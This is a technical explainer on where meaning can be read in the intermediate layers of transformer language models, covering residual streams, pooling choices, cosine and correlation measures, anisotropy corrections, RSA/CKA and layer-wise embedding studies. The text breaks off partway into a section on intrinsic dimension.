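# Locating semantic content in the intermediate layers of large language models

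## What is a layer, and what would it mean for meaning to be located in one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass the input through a stack of similarly built processing steps called layers. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B has 64, and GPT-3 has 96. Between one layer and the next, the model holds only lists of numbers, so any information it has computed about the text's meaning must be in those numbers. Researchers want to know at what depth that information is found, partly to understand the models better. The question also matters in practice because search and clustering software compares texts by comparing these lists of numbers, and its developers have to choose which layer to take them from.

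"At which layer is the meaning?" can be read as several questions, and researchers disagree partly because they are answering different ones. Telling these questions apart requires a fairly exact understanding of what a layer does.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Suppose a model receives one of these two texts:

> The river had flooded, so they avoided the bank

> The money had vanished, so they avoided the bank

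The model's software first cuts the text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. The software then looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers) in a table called the input embedding. In Qwen3-32B, each vector has 5,120 numbers, as Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) report in *Where meaning lives*. At this stage, the vector for "bank" is the same in both texts.

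Every layer then updates the vector at every position, in two steps. Attention computes a weighted mix of information from this position and other positions, and adds the result to the vector. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on that one position alone and adds a result of its own. Write h_ℓ for the hidden state, the vector at a position after layer ℓ, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ for what attention and the MLP contribute:

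h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

In the standard design, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally, the MLP output m_ℓ depends on h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ, so the MLP works on a vector that already includes the attention output a_ℓ. The layer adds both outputs to the old vector h_(ℓ−1) without overwriting it. *DySem* (2026) expands the formula over all layers, which gives the last hidden state as the input embedding plus the sum of every attention and MLP output.

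*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a channel through which all layers communicate. Information that one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it, and the paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information in this way. It also stresses that only attention moves information between positions. In a decoder-only model, the kind that generates text, each position receives information only from earlier ones. So "river" can affect the vector at "bank" from layer 1 onwards. Had the text been "The bank of the river was muddy", the vector at "bank" would hold nothing about the river at any layer, because "river" comes after "bank".

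After the last layer, L, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into scores:

logits = W_U norm(h_L)

Here h_L is that last hidden state, and norm normalizes the vector to a standard scale. W_U is the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalized hidden state. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

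Elhage and colleagues warn that the unembedding, despite its name, should not be read as the embedding run backwards. In a model with no layers, the two matrices together could at best approximate how often one token follows another, for example by predicting "Obama" after "Barack". The embedding encodes the current token, while the unembedding scores candidates for the next one, so somewhere between the two the contents of the residual stream have to change from identifying the current token to predicting what follows it.

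### Counting layers

Comparisons between models use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, because layer 20 can be near the end of one model and in the first third of another. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), for example, the best layer for reading off whether an answer is correct was layer 9 of 16 in one Llama model and layer 21 of 32 in another. Their relative depths are fairly close, at 0.56 and 0.66.

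The measure depends on conventions that do not fit some newer designs well. The number of points to examine varies between models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) counts 29 checkpoints in the residual stream of the 28-layer GPT-J, but 2L + 2 in ModernBERT, where L is the number of layers, because it also counts the state between attention and MLP. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists GLM-5.4, a November 2026 model that runs its layers 27 to 54 twice. Its 78 layers are therefore applied 106 times in total, and "layer 40" refers to two different points in the computation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes 40 layers divided into two blocks of 20 with different roles, so a relative depth of 0.5 marks a structural boundary in that model but not in a Llama model.

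A more serious complication is that some recent models no longer have a single residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) both describe several parallel streams, four in Motif 3, with learned rules for mixing them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not transfer directly. Most of the evidence on depth comes from studies of single-stream models (BERT, GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), and how much of it applies to models with several streams is an open question.

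### The picture from BERT

The best-known account of which layers hold which information comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). It studied BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words and so uses context on both sides of a word. Tenney and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take hidden states as input, on eight labelling tasks. The probes could recover parts of speech earliest, then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference (which expressions pick out the same thing). Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers and semantic information was spread over nearly all of them, but many readers took away a simpler picture, with syntax in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that in another study supporting this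 picture, only one semantic task did best at the last layer, while three peaked around the middle and then got considerably worse. Generative models also fit the picture only in part. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models and found that grammatical features such as tense and number stay readable at every depth, with accuracy near 0.9 or above in English. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) found that simple facts about an object, such as whether it is edible, are most readable in layers 2 to 7 of a 28-layer Llama model, which is early for meaning. Relations between two objects peaked somewhat deeper, as a hierarchy would predict, but in an 80-layer Llama they peaked twice. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) still invokes the simpler picture.

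### What counts as meaning

Edibility and coreference are both matters of meaning, but there is no reason to expect them at the same depth. Since researchers cannot inspect a layer for meaning as such, they can look for semantic content in a narrower sense: whatever two texts with the same meaning but different wording share, as determined by some test. Four kinds of test are common, and each misses something.

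The paraphrase test applies the definition most directly. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses triplets: a text, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that repeats most of the text's words but changes the meaning. A layer passes if the text and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Without the distractor, a layer could pass by registering only shared words. But the test covers only the changes of meaning in its datasets. One of the paper's two datasets mainly swaps named entities, the other alters attributes and relations, and neither has much bearing on irony or tone.

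Translation changes the wording more thoroughly, but a model may fail to align translations because it knows one of the languages poorly. *MEXA* (2024) scores how well a model's representations of sentences in other languages align with those of their English counterparts. For Standard Arabic, the score is 0.05 in Llama 2 7B and 0.86 in Llama 3.1 8B. The older model had probably learned very little Arabic, so its low score is weak evidence that it has no place for meaning.

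Word-sense tests hold the word constant while the meaning varies. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, took words such as "bank" and "mouse" in pairs of sentences and measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states, which is zero when the vectors point the same way. This kind of test doesn't measure how words combine into a statement, and it also picks up differences unrelated to sense. As a control, they compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median distance was 0.22 for the control and 0.55 for the homonyms. That gap is large, but some of it may come from the surrounding words rather than the sense, because the control sentences share all their words and the homonym sentences share few.

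Human ratings offer another test of meaning. Tikhomirova and Wulff tried to predict 58 measures from psychology, including how concrete or pleasant people find a word, from the hidden states of ten models. These measures usually apply to words in isolation, so "bank" gets a single score for both its senses, and some, such as word frequency, have little to do with meaning. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared ratings of 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, with the input embeddings of Gemma 3 models, which are the vectors before any layer has run, and found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The ratings test therefore correctly finds a fair amount of meaning at depth zero, even though a word-sense test on the two "bank" texts can correctly find none there, since the two vectors for "bank" are identical.

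### Four claims about one layer

Fix the test, then, and let the content be the sense of "bank" in the flooded-river text and the vanished-money text. "The sense is at layer ℓ" can still mean any of four things:

1. *Recoverable*: some procedure, however elaborate, can tell from the hidden state at layer ℓ which sense is in play.
2. *Easy to read*: a simple procedure can do it, such as a linear probe or a plain comparison of distances.
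3. *Used*: the rest of the computation depends on the difference at layer ℓ, so that changing it there changes the output.
4. *Committed*: no layer after ℓ changes the sense any more.

The second and third each entail the first, but neither entails the other. A sense can be easy to read where the model doesn't use it, and the model can use a sense in a form that a simple probe can't read.

The sense of "bank" becomes recoverable at layer 1 at the earliest, when attention can first bring in something from "river" or "money". Since additions persist by default, it may well remain recoverable to the end. Ease of reading has a different profile. In Qwen2.5-32B, Scott and colleagues found a median distance between the two hidden states of an ambiguous word of 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. (Their material includes "The bank of the river was muddy", where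 the distance at "bank" can only reflect the words before it, so the figures are a rough guide to sense.)

The model may stop using the sense of "bank" at an earlier layer than probe readings suggest. Later words can get the sense only through attention to the position of "bank". After the layers that retrieve it have run, the vector at that position may still encode the sense, even though only the prediction of the token right after "bank" depends on it. A probe cannot detect this. Tenney and colleagues acknowledged that finding a pattern with their own method "does not tell us how it is used". Testing whether the model uses the pattern requires an intervention such as activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and records the effect on the output. Li and Subramani intervened by pushing hidden states from one grammatical form towards another,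 and found this less effective in the middle layers of some models even though probes still identified the form accurately. However, they judged success by their own classifier and not by what the model went on to write, so their result is a warning about probes but not direct evidence that the model had stopped using the information.

A model has committed to an interpretation at layer ℓ only if every later layer keeps it, so a measurement at ℓ alone cannot establish commitment, even when the interpretation is easy to read there. Tenney and colleagues give the example "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". Probes on BERT's lower layers labelled "toronto" a place. In higher layers, after identifying "toronto" as the thing being smoked, the probes labelled it an organization, the sports team.

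In a hypothetical 32-layer model, the sense of "bank" could be recoverable from layer 1, easiest to read at layer 15, useful to later words only through layer 20, and open to revision until layer 24.

### Two kinds of commitment

A model can also commit to an interpretation of the input and to a next token at different layers. A full stop is a likely continuation of both "bank" texts. A model could rank the full stop clearly first by layer 10 without having resolved whether the bank is a riverside or a business. It could also have resolved that by layer 10 while "and", "until" and the full stop still have similar probabilities at layer 30.

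The leading candidate for the next token changes a good deal with depth, according to lenses, which are methods that read an intermediate hidden state as scores over the vocabulary. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used a different lens and found a similar contrast near the end of the network. When Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" were near the top of the readout at intermediate layers, and the readout switched to the next token only in the last few layers. Words related to the instruction had already been in the readout for many layers, so the late switch does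 not show that the instruction was still open to interpretation until then. Scott and colleagues likewise found that the predictions after an ambiguous word differed most in the final layers, well past the depth at which the word's two hidden states differed most. A late change in the predicted token is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model settled on a meaning late.

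## How is an embedding taken from a layer and correlated with meaning?

The most direct way to test whether meaning is easy to read at a layer is to turn each text into one vector at that layer, measure how close the vectors are to one another, and check whether the texts with close vectors are the ones people judge similar in meaning. This requires no trained probe. Repeating the test at every layer gives a layer curve, which plots the score against depth. Each step involves a choice, and in one large experiment, changing a single choice moved the average position of the curve's peak from about 30% of the network's depth to about 72%.

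### From hidden states to one vector

The researcher first runs the model on a text and saves the hidden state at every position after every layer. Standard software does this with one setting, but it is easy to misnumber the layers. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, notes that the list returned by the Hugging Face library starts with the input embedding at index 0, so the first layer's output is at index 1. The choice of software matters much less. Jeong extracted the same vectors from a Llama model with two tools and got a cosine of 0.999998 between them.

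A text of 20 tokens now has 20 hidden states at each layer, and a comparison of texts needs one. Reducing many vectors to one is called pooling. Write h_(ℓ,t) for the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ, T for the number of tokens, and e_ℓ for the resulting layer embedding. The two commonest choices are:

- last token: e_ℓ = h_(ℓ,T)
- mean: e_ℓ = (1/T) Σ_t h_(ℓ,t)

Max pooling, a less common choice, takes the largest value in each dimension across all positions.

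The last token is the only position in a decoder-only model that can draw on the whole text. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026), a study of paraphrases, uses it for that reason and because it directly supports next-token prediction. However, a vector used to predict the next token may hold less information about the text that came before. Mean pooling gives early positions as much weight as the last one, even though they lack the later context.

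Experiments disagree on which pooling method works best. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested how well a single direction in the hidden states detects concepts such as sentiment. The last token did significantly better than mean or max pooling in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for descriptions of colours, where mean and max pooling behaved alike, while the last token could be unstable and varied with the model. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scored sentences for environmental, social and governance content, and the last token was best for environmental content and max pooling for the other two. It does not seem possible to predict the best pooling method in advance, so a claim about depth is safer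 if it holds under more than one.

A researcher can also add words to the text to make certain positions more informative. *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several such methods on Llama 2 7B. One wraps the sentence in a prompt ending "means in one word:" and an opening quotation mark, then takes the hidden state at that mark, where the model is about to produce a one-word summary. Another repeats the sentence and averages the hidden states over only the second copy, whose tokens can attend to the whole of the first. The methods were tested on seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had scored for similarity from 0 to 5. Average agreement with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 for the plain mean over tokens, 0.66 for the repeated sentence and 0.70 for the one-word prompt.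 The last two figures come from earlier papers, so the results may also reflect differences in details such as the layer used. Even so, 0.47 does not measure all the sentence meaning that Llama 2 can represent.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B a longer prompt. It listed descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the word it describes, and ended with a new description and an arrow. They kept the hidden state at that last arrow, from the next-to-last layer. With 72 examples in the prompt, similarities between these vectors correlated at 0.776 with human ratings of 999 word pairs, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector. But these vectors reflect what the model can work out when prompted for a concept, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that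 models do not necessarily use such representations when they generate ordinary text.

For single words, the choice is mainly about context. Tikhomirova and Wulff extracted each word in three ways: alone, inside the fixed question "What is the meaning of the word ...?", and as an average over 50 natural sentences c_1 to c_50 that contain the word w:

e_ℓ(w) = (1/50) Σ_i h_ℓ(w, c_i)

They also averaged across tokens when a word was split into several. Their probes predicted human ratings better from either kind of context than from the word alone, and best from the 50-sentence average. The curves for isolated words also peaked later. These differences were about as large as the differences between models.

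### From two vectors to a correlation

With one vector per text, the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. To see whether cosines follow meaning, a researcher needs a reference, such as human ratings of the same pairs. Take five invented sentence pairs that people rated from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning):

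| Sentence pair | Human rating | Cosine at the layer | Human rank | Layer rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.85 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0.97 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 0.90 | 5 | 4 |

Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line relates the ratings x to the cosines y:

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the means. For the table it gives 0.76.

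Nothing guarantees that a cosine rises in a straight line with human judgement, so most studies of sentence similarity use Spearman's correlation, which looks only at ranks. With d_i for the difference between the two ranks of item i, and n items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

The absolute rank differences in the table are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so their squares add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. When items tie, as human ratings often do, researchers usually give them their average rank and compute Pearson's correlation on the ranks.

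Kendall's correlation counts agreements about order. There are n(n − 1)/2 ways to pick two rows of the table, which is 10 here. If C is the number that both rankings put in the same order (concordant) and D the number they put in opposite orders (discordant), then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The layer reverses A and B, and also D and E, so there are two discordant pairs (D = 2) and eight concordant pairs (C = 8), giving τ = 0.6. Kendall's figure is lower than Spearman's for the same data, so it is unwise to compare a Kendall score in one study with a Spearman score in another. Five items are also far too few for any conclusion, because a random ordering has an 8 in 120 chance of a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more. Larger datasets reduce the uncertainty, but their correlations still need confidence intervals.

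### When cosine measures something other than meaning

All five cosines in the table are at least 0.80, even for sentences that people found unrelated. Real models also produce high cosines for unrelated text because their vectors crowd into a few directions, which is called anisotropy. If vectors were spread evenly over a space of 768 dimensions, the cosine of two random ones would rarely be more than 0.1 from zero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) shows that average cosines in actual transformers are far outside the range an even spread would produce. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured an average cosine between random tokens of 0.885 in the last layer of GPT-2 and 0.98 in layer 11 of XLNet.

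Timkey and van Schijndel traced the high average cosine between unrelated tokens to a handful of dimensions. Cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could work out how much each contributes on average. A single dimension out of 768 supplied 76% of the average cosine in GPT-2's last layer and more than 99% in layers 10 and 11 of XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, the largest contributor has a mean value of 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose two tokens both have the value 180 in that dimension and are unrelated in the other 767. Those 767 dimensions add only about 767 × 0.77² ≈ 455 to each vector's squared length, against 180² = 32,400, so the cosine is 32,400/32,855, or 0.986. Two tokens that also matched in the other 767 dimensions would score 1, which is only 0.014 higher.

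High cosines do not by themselves weaken a correlation, because adding 0.5 to every cosine, or halving them all, leaves Pearson, Spearman and Kendall unchanged. For the same reason, rescaling the cosines cannot improve a weak correlation, so any correction has to change the vectors before the cosines are computed. Jeong found weak correlations with the base version of Gemma-3 1B, where anisotropy reached 0.997 and the similarities among 21 emotion concepts correlated at only about 0.20 with those of every other model, whatever its family.

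Dominant dimensions cause more serious trouble when they also vary a great deal from token to token, because they then determine which pairs count as similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained less than 3% of the variance in the old ones. When they removed three from GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 23%. The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, but setting them to zero hardly changed either model's predictions. An uncorrected cosine at these layers therefore mostly reflects punctuation and position, and captures little of what the model uses.

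Newer models also have extreme values, but at different depths. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that a few tokens in Llama and Qwen models develop values in a few dimensions that are often several orders of magnitude above normal. In Llama 2 7B, these values appear in layer 2 of 32 and disappear in layer 31, where the model adds an almost equal value of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, they last from layer 7 until the final two layers, 35 and 36. These values distort mean-pooled embeddings. If one token out of 20 has the value 1,000 in some dimension and the rest have values near 1, the mean is about 51, and every text with such a token gets a similar large component unrelated to its meaning. The distortion affects nearly the whole network except its two ends, whereas in GPT-2 and XLNet it was worst at the end. Leaving the affected tokens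 out of the mean avoids this distortion.

The simplest correction to the vectors is to center them by subtracting the layer's mean vector, computed over many texts, before taking cosines. Centering can matter more in deeper layers. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the length of the mean vector rises from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 across those of Gemma-2. In GPT-2, the typical distance of a token's average vector from that mean falls from 0.8 to 0.3 of the mean's length. Without centering, a layer-by-layer curve for GPT-2 therefore mixes changes in meaning with a shift in the position of all the vectors together.

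Centering doesn't reduce the variance of a dominant dimension. Standardizing does, by also dividing each dimension i by its standard deviation:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Timkey and van Schijndel compared the corrections on four datasets of human word-similarity ratings. Centering helped most models but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, and standardizing worked best overall. After standardizing, the late layers agreed with human ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. The steep fall towards the end of the uncorrected curves was therefore largely caused by the measure, so a decline in an uncorrected cosine curve is poor evidence that meaning has become harder to find. Their models were small, with 12 layers, and the test covered only word similarity, so late declines in today's models may well have other causes.

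Another correction removes the few directions along which the vectors vary most, but the result depends heavily on how many are removed. Whitening rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) used it to bring the average cosine between random vectors down to between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven models tested. Whitening almost guarantees this, so only a comparison with ratings can show whether the remaining similarities track meaning any better. Another method, rank-based similarity, replaces the numbers in each vector with their ranks and correlates the ranks, so that a value of 180 counts only as the largest of 768. (This Spearman correlation is across the dimensions of two vectors, separate from the one across text pairs.) Rank-based similarity needs no sample of other texts, but Timkey and van Schijndel found that it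 often helped less than standardizing. Xu and colleagues made it their main measure and found that cosine followed similarity of meaning, while the rank version also followed association, such as the relation between "coffee" and "cup".

### Comparing whole similarity matrices

Rated pairs cover only a few of the possible comparisons, whereas representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses every pair. For n words, a researcher computes the cosine between the embeddings of every two words and puts the results in an n × n matrix. A second matrix holds the similarities of the same words according to some reference. RSA then correlates the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal of the first matrix with the corresponding entries of the second.

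RSA comes from neuroscience, where *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes it for patterns of brain activity, using dissimilarities in place of similarities. It is convenient because, as *Representational geometry* explains, it does not require matching each neuron in one brain to a neuron in another. Likewise, it can compare a layer of 4,096 dimensions with one of 768, or with a table of human judgements, which has no dimensions. *ReSi* (2024) distinguishes the inner function, which compares two items, from the outer function, which compares the two resulting lists. A score is hard to interpret without knowing both functions.

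RSA can show how much a layer's arrangement of concepts changes with the extraction method. Xu and colleagues compared the matrix they got with 120 examples in the prompt to matrices from prompts with fewer examples. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. Jeong found far less stability for emotions. He compared matrices from vectors taken while a model processed passages about an emotion with matrices from vectors taken while it generated text. They correlated at 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.09 in Mistral 7B. Many researchers would consider lowering the numerical precision from 16 to 8 bits routine, but in Mistral the 16-bit and 8-bit matrices correlated at only 0.22 with the rest of the protocol matched.

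Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative. Let X and Y hold the vectors of the same n texts from two layers or models, one row per text, and let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ be the matrices of dot products between rows. In its usual linear form,

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)), with HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the mean (1 is a column of n ones), and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centered matrices, with values from 0 to 1.

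*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) treats RSA and linear CKA as two ways of comparing essentially the same matrices. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the main difference is that CKA uses dot products, while RSA typically uses a correlation or cosine. Texts whose vectors have larger magnitudes therefore count for more in CKA. CKA includes a centering step, and rotating or uniformly scaling the space does not change the score, but a single dimension with very high variance can still dominate it. The standard formula is also biased, so *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) replaced it with an unbiased estimate whose value does not depend on batch size. Researchers mostly use CKA to compare layers with each other. A high score between layers 10 and 20 means that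 they arrange the texts similarly, but it does not show whether either arrangement follows meaning.

### Eight models and four ways to extract a word

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) applied RSA on a scale large enough to show how the extraction step affects a layer curve. The study used 5,000 frequent English nouns and eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 28 to 42 layers. Its main reference was each model's own behaviour in two word tasks from psychology, over more than 17.5 million trials.

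In the forced-choice task, the model had to pick the two of 16 candidate words most closely related to a cue word. Each cue had 313 trials, enough for every other noun to appear once as a candidate. In the free-association task, the model produced five associations to each cue in each of 126 runs. Schiekiera and colleagues counted the responses to each cue, gave less weight to words that came up whatever the cue, and computed the cosine between the weighted counts for each pair of cues. These cosines form a matrix of how similar the nouns are, judged by the model's responses.

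They extracted each noun's hidden states in four ways: from the question about its meaning that Tikhomirova and Wulff also used, from the forced-choice instructions without the candidates, from the free-association instructions, and as an average over 50 natural sentences. They then centered the vectors, computed cosines at each layer, and calculated the Pearson correlation between these cosines and the reference over 500,000 sampled word pairs.

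Averaged over models, layers and extraction methods, the hidden-state similarities correlated at 0.43 with forced choice but only 0.18 with free association. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to the form of the data. Forced choice limits all responses to one shared list, while free associations come from an open vocabulary, so two related cues may have few responses in common. The hidden-state similarities correlated at 0.20 with FastText and 0.11 with BERT. The highest correlation, 0.74, was with the average hidden-state similarity in the other seven models, which means that much of what forced choice recovers is probably common to all eight. But some of it is specific to each model, since a classifier given a noun's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other nouns could tell 99.96% of the time which model had produced them.

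The curves for forced choice peaked at around 30% depth, on average, under all three fixed prompts. Under the 50-sentence average they peaked at around 72%. The models, the nouns, the reference and the formula were the same, and only the text around the noun had changed. A second measure, the overlap between each noun's nearest neighbours in the two matrices, also put the peak much later for the 50-sentence average. (The paper's appendix places the late RSA peak at layer 42, but only one of the eight models, Gemma-2 9B, has that many layers, so the figure in relative depth is the better guide.)

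The plain question about the word's meaning peaks early even though, unlike the other two early-peaking prompts, it doesn't contain the instructions of the behavioural tasks, so those instructions don't seem necessary for an early peak. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over natural sentences dilutes the word's signal by mixing senses and topics. This fits the average's lower correlation, 0.35 against 0.43 to 0.46 for the prompts, but doesn't obviously explain its later peak. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is next-token prediction. In a fixed prompt, the same punctuation mark or line break follows every noun, so the nouns' vectors may lose some of their differences as the late layers shift towards predicting it. In natural sentences, the next words vary in ways that depend on the noun.

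This result is puzzling because the 50-sentence average was the best method in the probing results. The difference is probably that a probe learns how to weight each direction and can ignore the traces of topic and context that remain after averaging, while cosine similarity uses every direction without learned weights. Centering removes only what all the nouns share, but it did help here. In a regression that predicted the hidden-state similarities of unseen nouns from behaviour and the other references, centering raised the variance explained from 50% to 59%, and the best layers stayed at comparable depths.

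Schiekiera and colleagues note that their study covers only frequent English nouns and that its correlations cannot show that the hidden-state similarities cause the behaviour. Neither limit weakens the finding about depth. The layer at which a curve peaks depends on both the model and the extraction method, so "meaning peaks at 30% depth in this model" is incomplete without the method. Two studies may report different peaks only because they put their words in different sentences. The choice of reference can also matter. Curves for different references had nearly the same shape under the three prompts, with an average correlation of 0.85, but the correlation was only 0.37 under the 50-sentence average. A developer who learns that an early layer works best for a noun in a fixed question has little reason to expect the same layer to work best for the average over a document.

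## At what depth is meaning easiest to read from the embeddings?

Software that needs one vector per text has usually taken it from the last layer. In most layer-by-layer comparisons, an earlier layer works better, often one near the middle, but how much earlier varies between studies. Some of this variation comes from how each study extracts the vector, and much of the rest from the kind of meaning it tests.

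### Embedding tasks at every layer

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored embeddings from every layer of several models on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard set of tests for text embeddings. The models included the decoder-only transformers Pythia and Llama 3, as well as BERT and Mamba, which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer outscored the last one. Average gains ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

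Only some of these tasks test meaning in the narrow sense of what paraphrases share. Nine involve scoring the similarity of sentence pairs, and three involve deciding whether two questions or tweets match. The other 20 involve sorting or ranking texts, for example by topic, emotion or a customer's intention, and a layer can do fairly well on many of those from vocabulary alone. The comparison also slightly favours intermediate layers, because it sets the best of them against the last layer alone. The best of 30 noisy scores will usually beat a single score even if no layer is really better. This effect is far too small to explain a gain of 16%, but it could explain a gain of 2%.

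Newer models show the same pattern. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) ran more than 54,000 probing evaluations on Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, using the multilingual version of MTEB. With vectors taken after a normalization step inside each layer, intermediate layers beat the last one in every model. The study also tested a fixed depth of 60% for all models, which avoids choosing the best layer after seeing the scores.

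### Compression within a text

Skean and colleagues explain the advantage of the middle layers by compression. Their main measure of it, prompt entropy, describes how widely the tokens of one text spread out at a given layer. Let Z hold the hidden states of the text's tokens, one per row, and let λ_1, λ_2, … be the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products ZZᵀ. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the tokens' total squared length lies along one direction. Dividing by the sum gives shares p_i, and the entropy of the shares is the prompt entropy:

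p_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j

S = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Take a text of four tokens whose vectors all have length 1. If the vectors are perpendicular, each direction has a share of 1/4 and S = log 4, or about 1.39. If they form two identical pairs, S = log 2, about 0.69. If all four are identical, S = 0. (This is the usual case of a more general formula, in which a parameter α controls how much the large eigenvalues count.)

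In Pythia, prompt entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the end. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as the model discarding unneeded detail while keeping what matters, so that the middle layers strike a balance between too much noise and too little information. Several observations fit this account. The dip deepens over the course of training and is more pronounced in larger Pythia models. It also appears in AIM, an image model that predicts the next patch much as a language model predicts the next token, and AIM's accuracy likewise peaks in the middle. In four other image models with different training objectives, accuracy rises all the way to the last layer. Skean and colleagues conclude that next-item prediction causes the dip in the middle layers.

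The evidence that the bottleneck produces better embeddings is weaker. Intermediate layers also outperform the last one in BERT, where prompt entropy stays high at every layer, and in Mamba, where it stays fairly flat, so compression cannot be the whole explanation. The same paper also suggests that the last layer becomes too specialized for the training objective, which could explain the result in all three language models without a dip in entropy. The paper reports strong correlations between its measures and task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M, but any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to correlate in a single model.

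Part of what looks like compression of meaning may also come from a few tokens with extreme values, because prompt entropy, as defined, does not scale the tokens to equal length. If one of the four perpendicular tokens were 100 times longer than the others, S would drop from 1.39 to about 0.003, although the other three would be as distinct as before. Llama and Qwen models have tokens with extreme values through most of their depth but not at the two ends, and the dip in entropy follows the same pattern.

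### More dimensions across texts

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a seemingly opposite result in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent features needed to describe a set of vectors locally, and found that it peaks in the middle layers.

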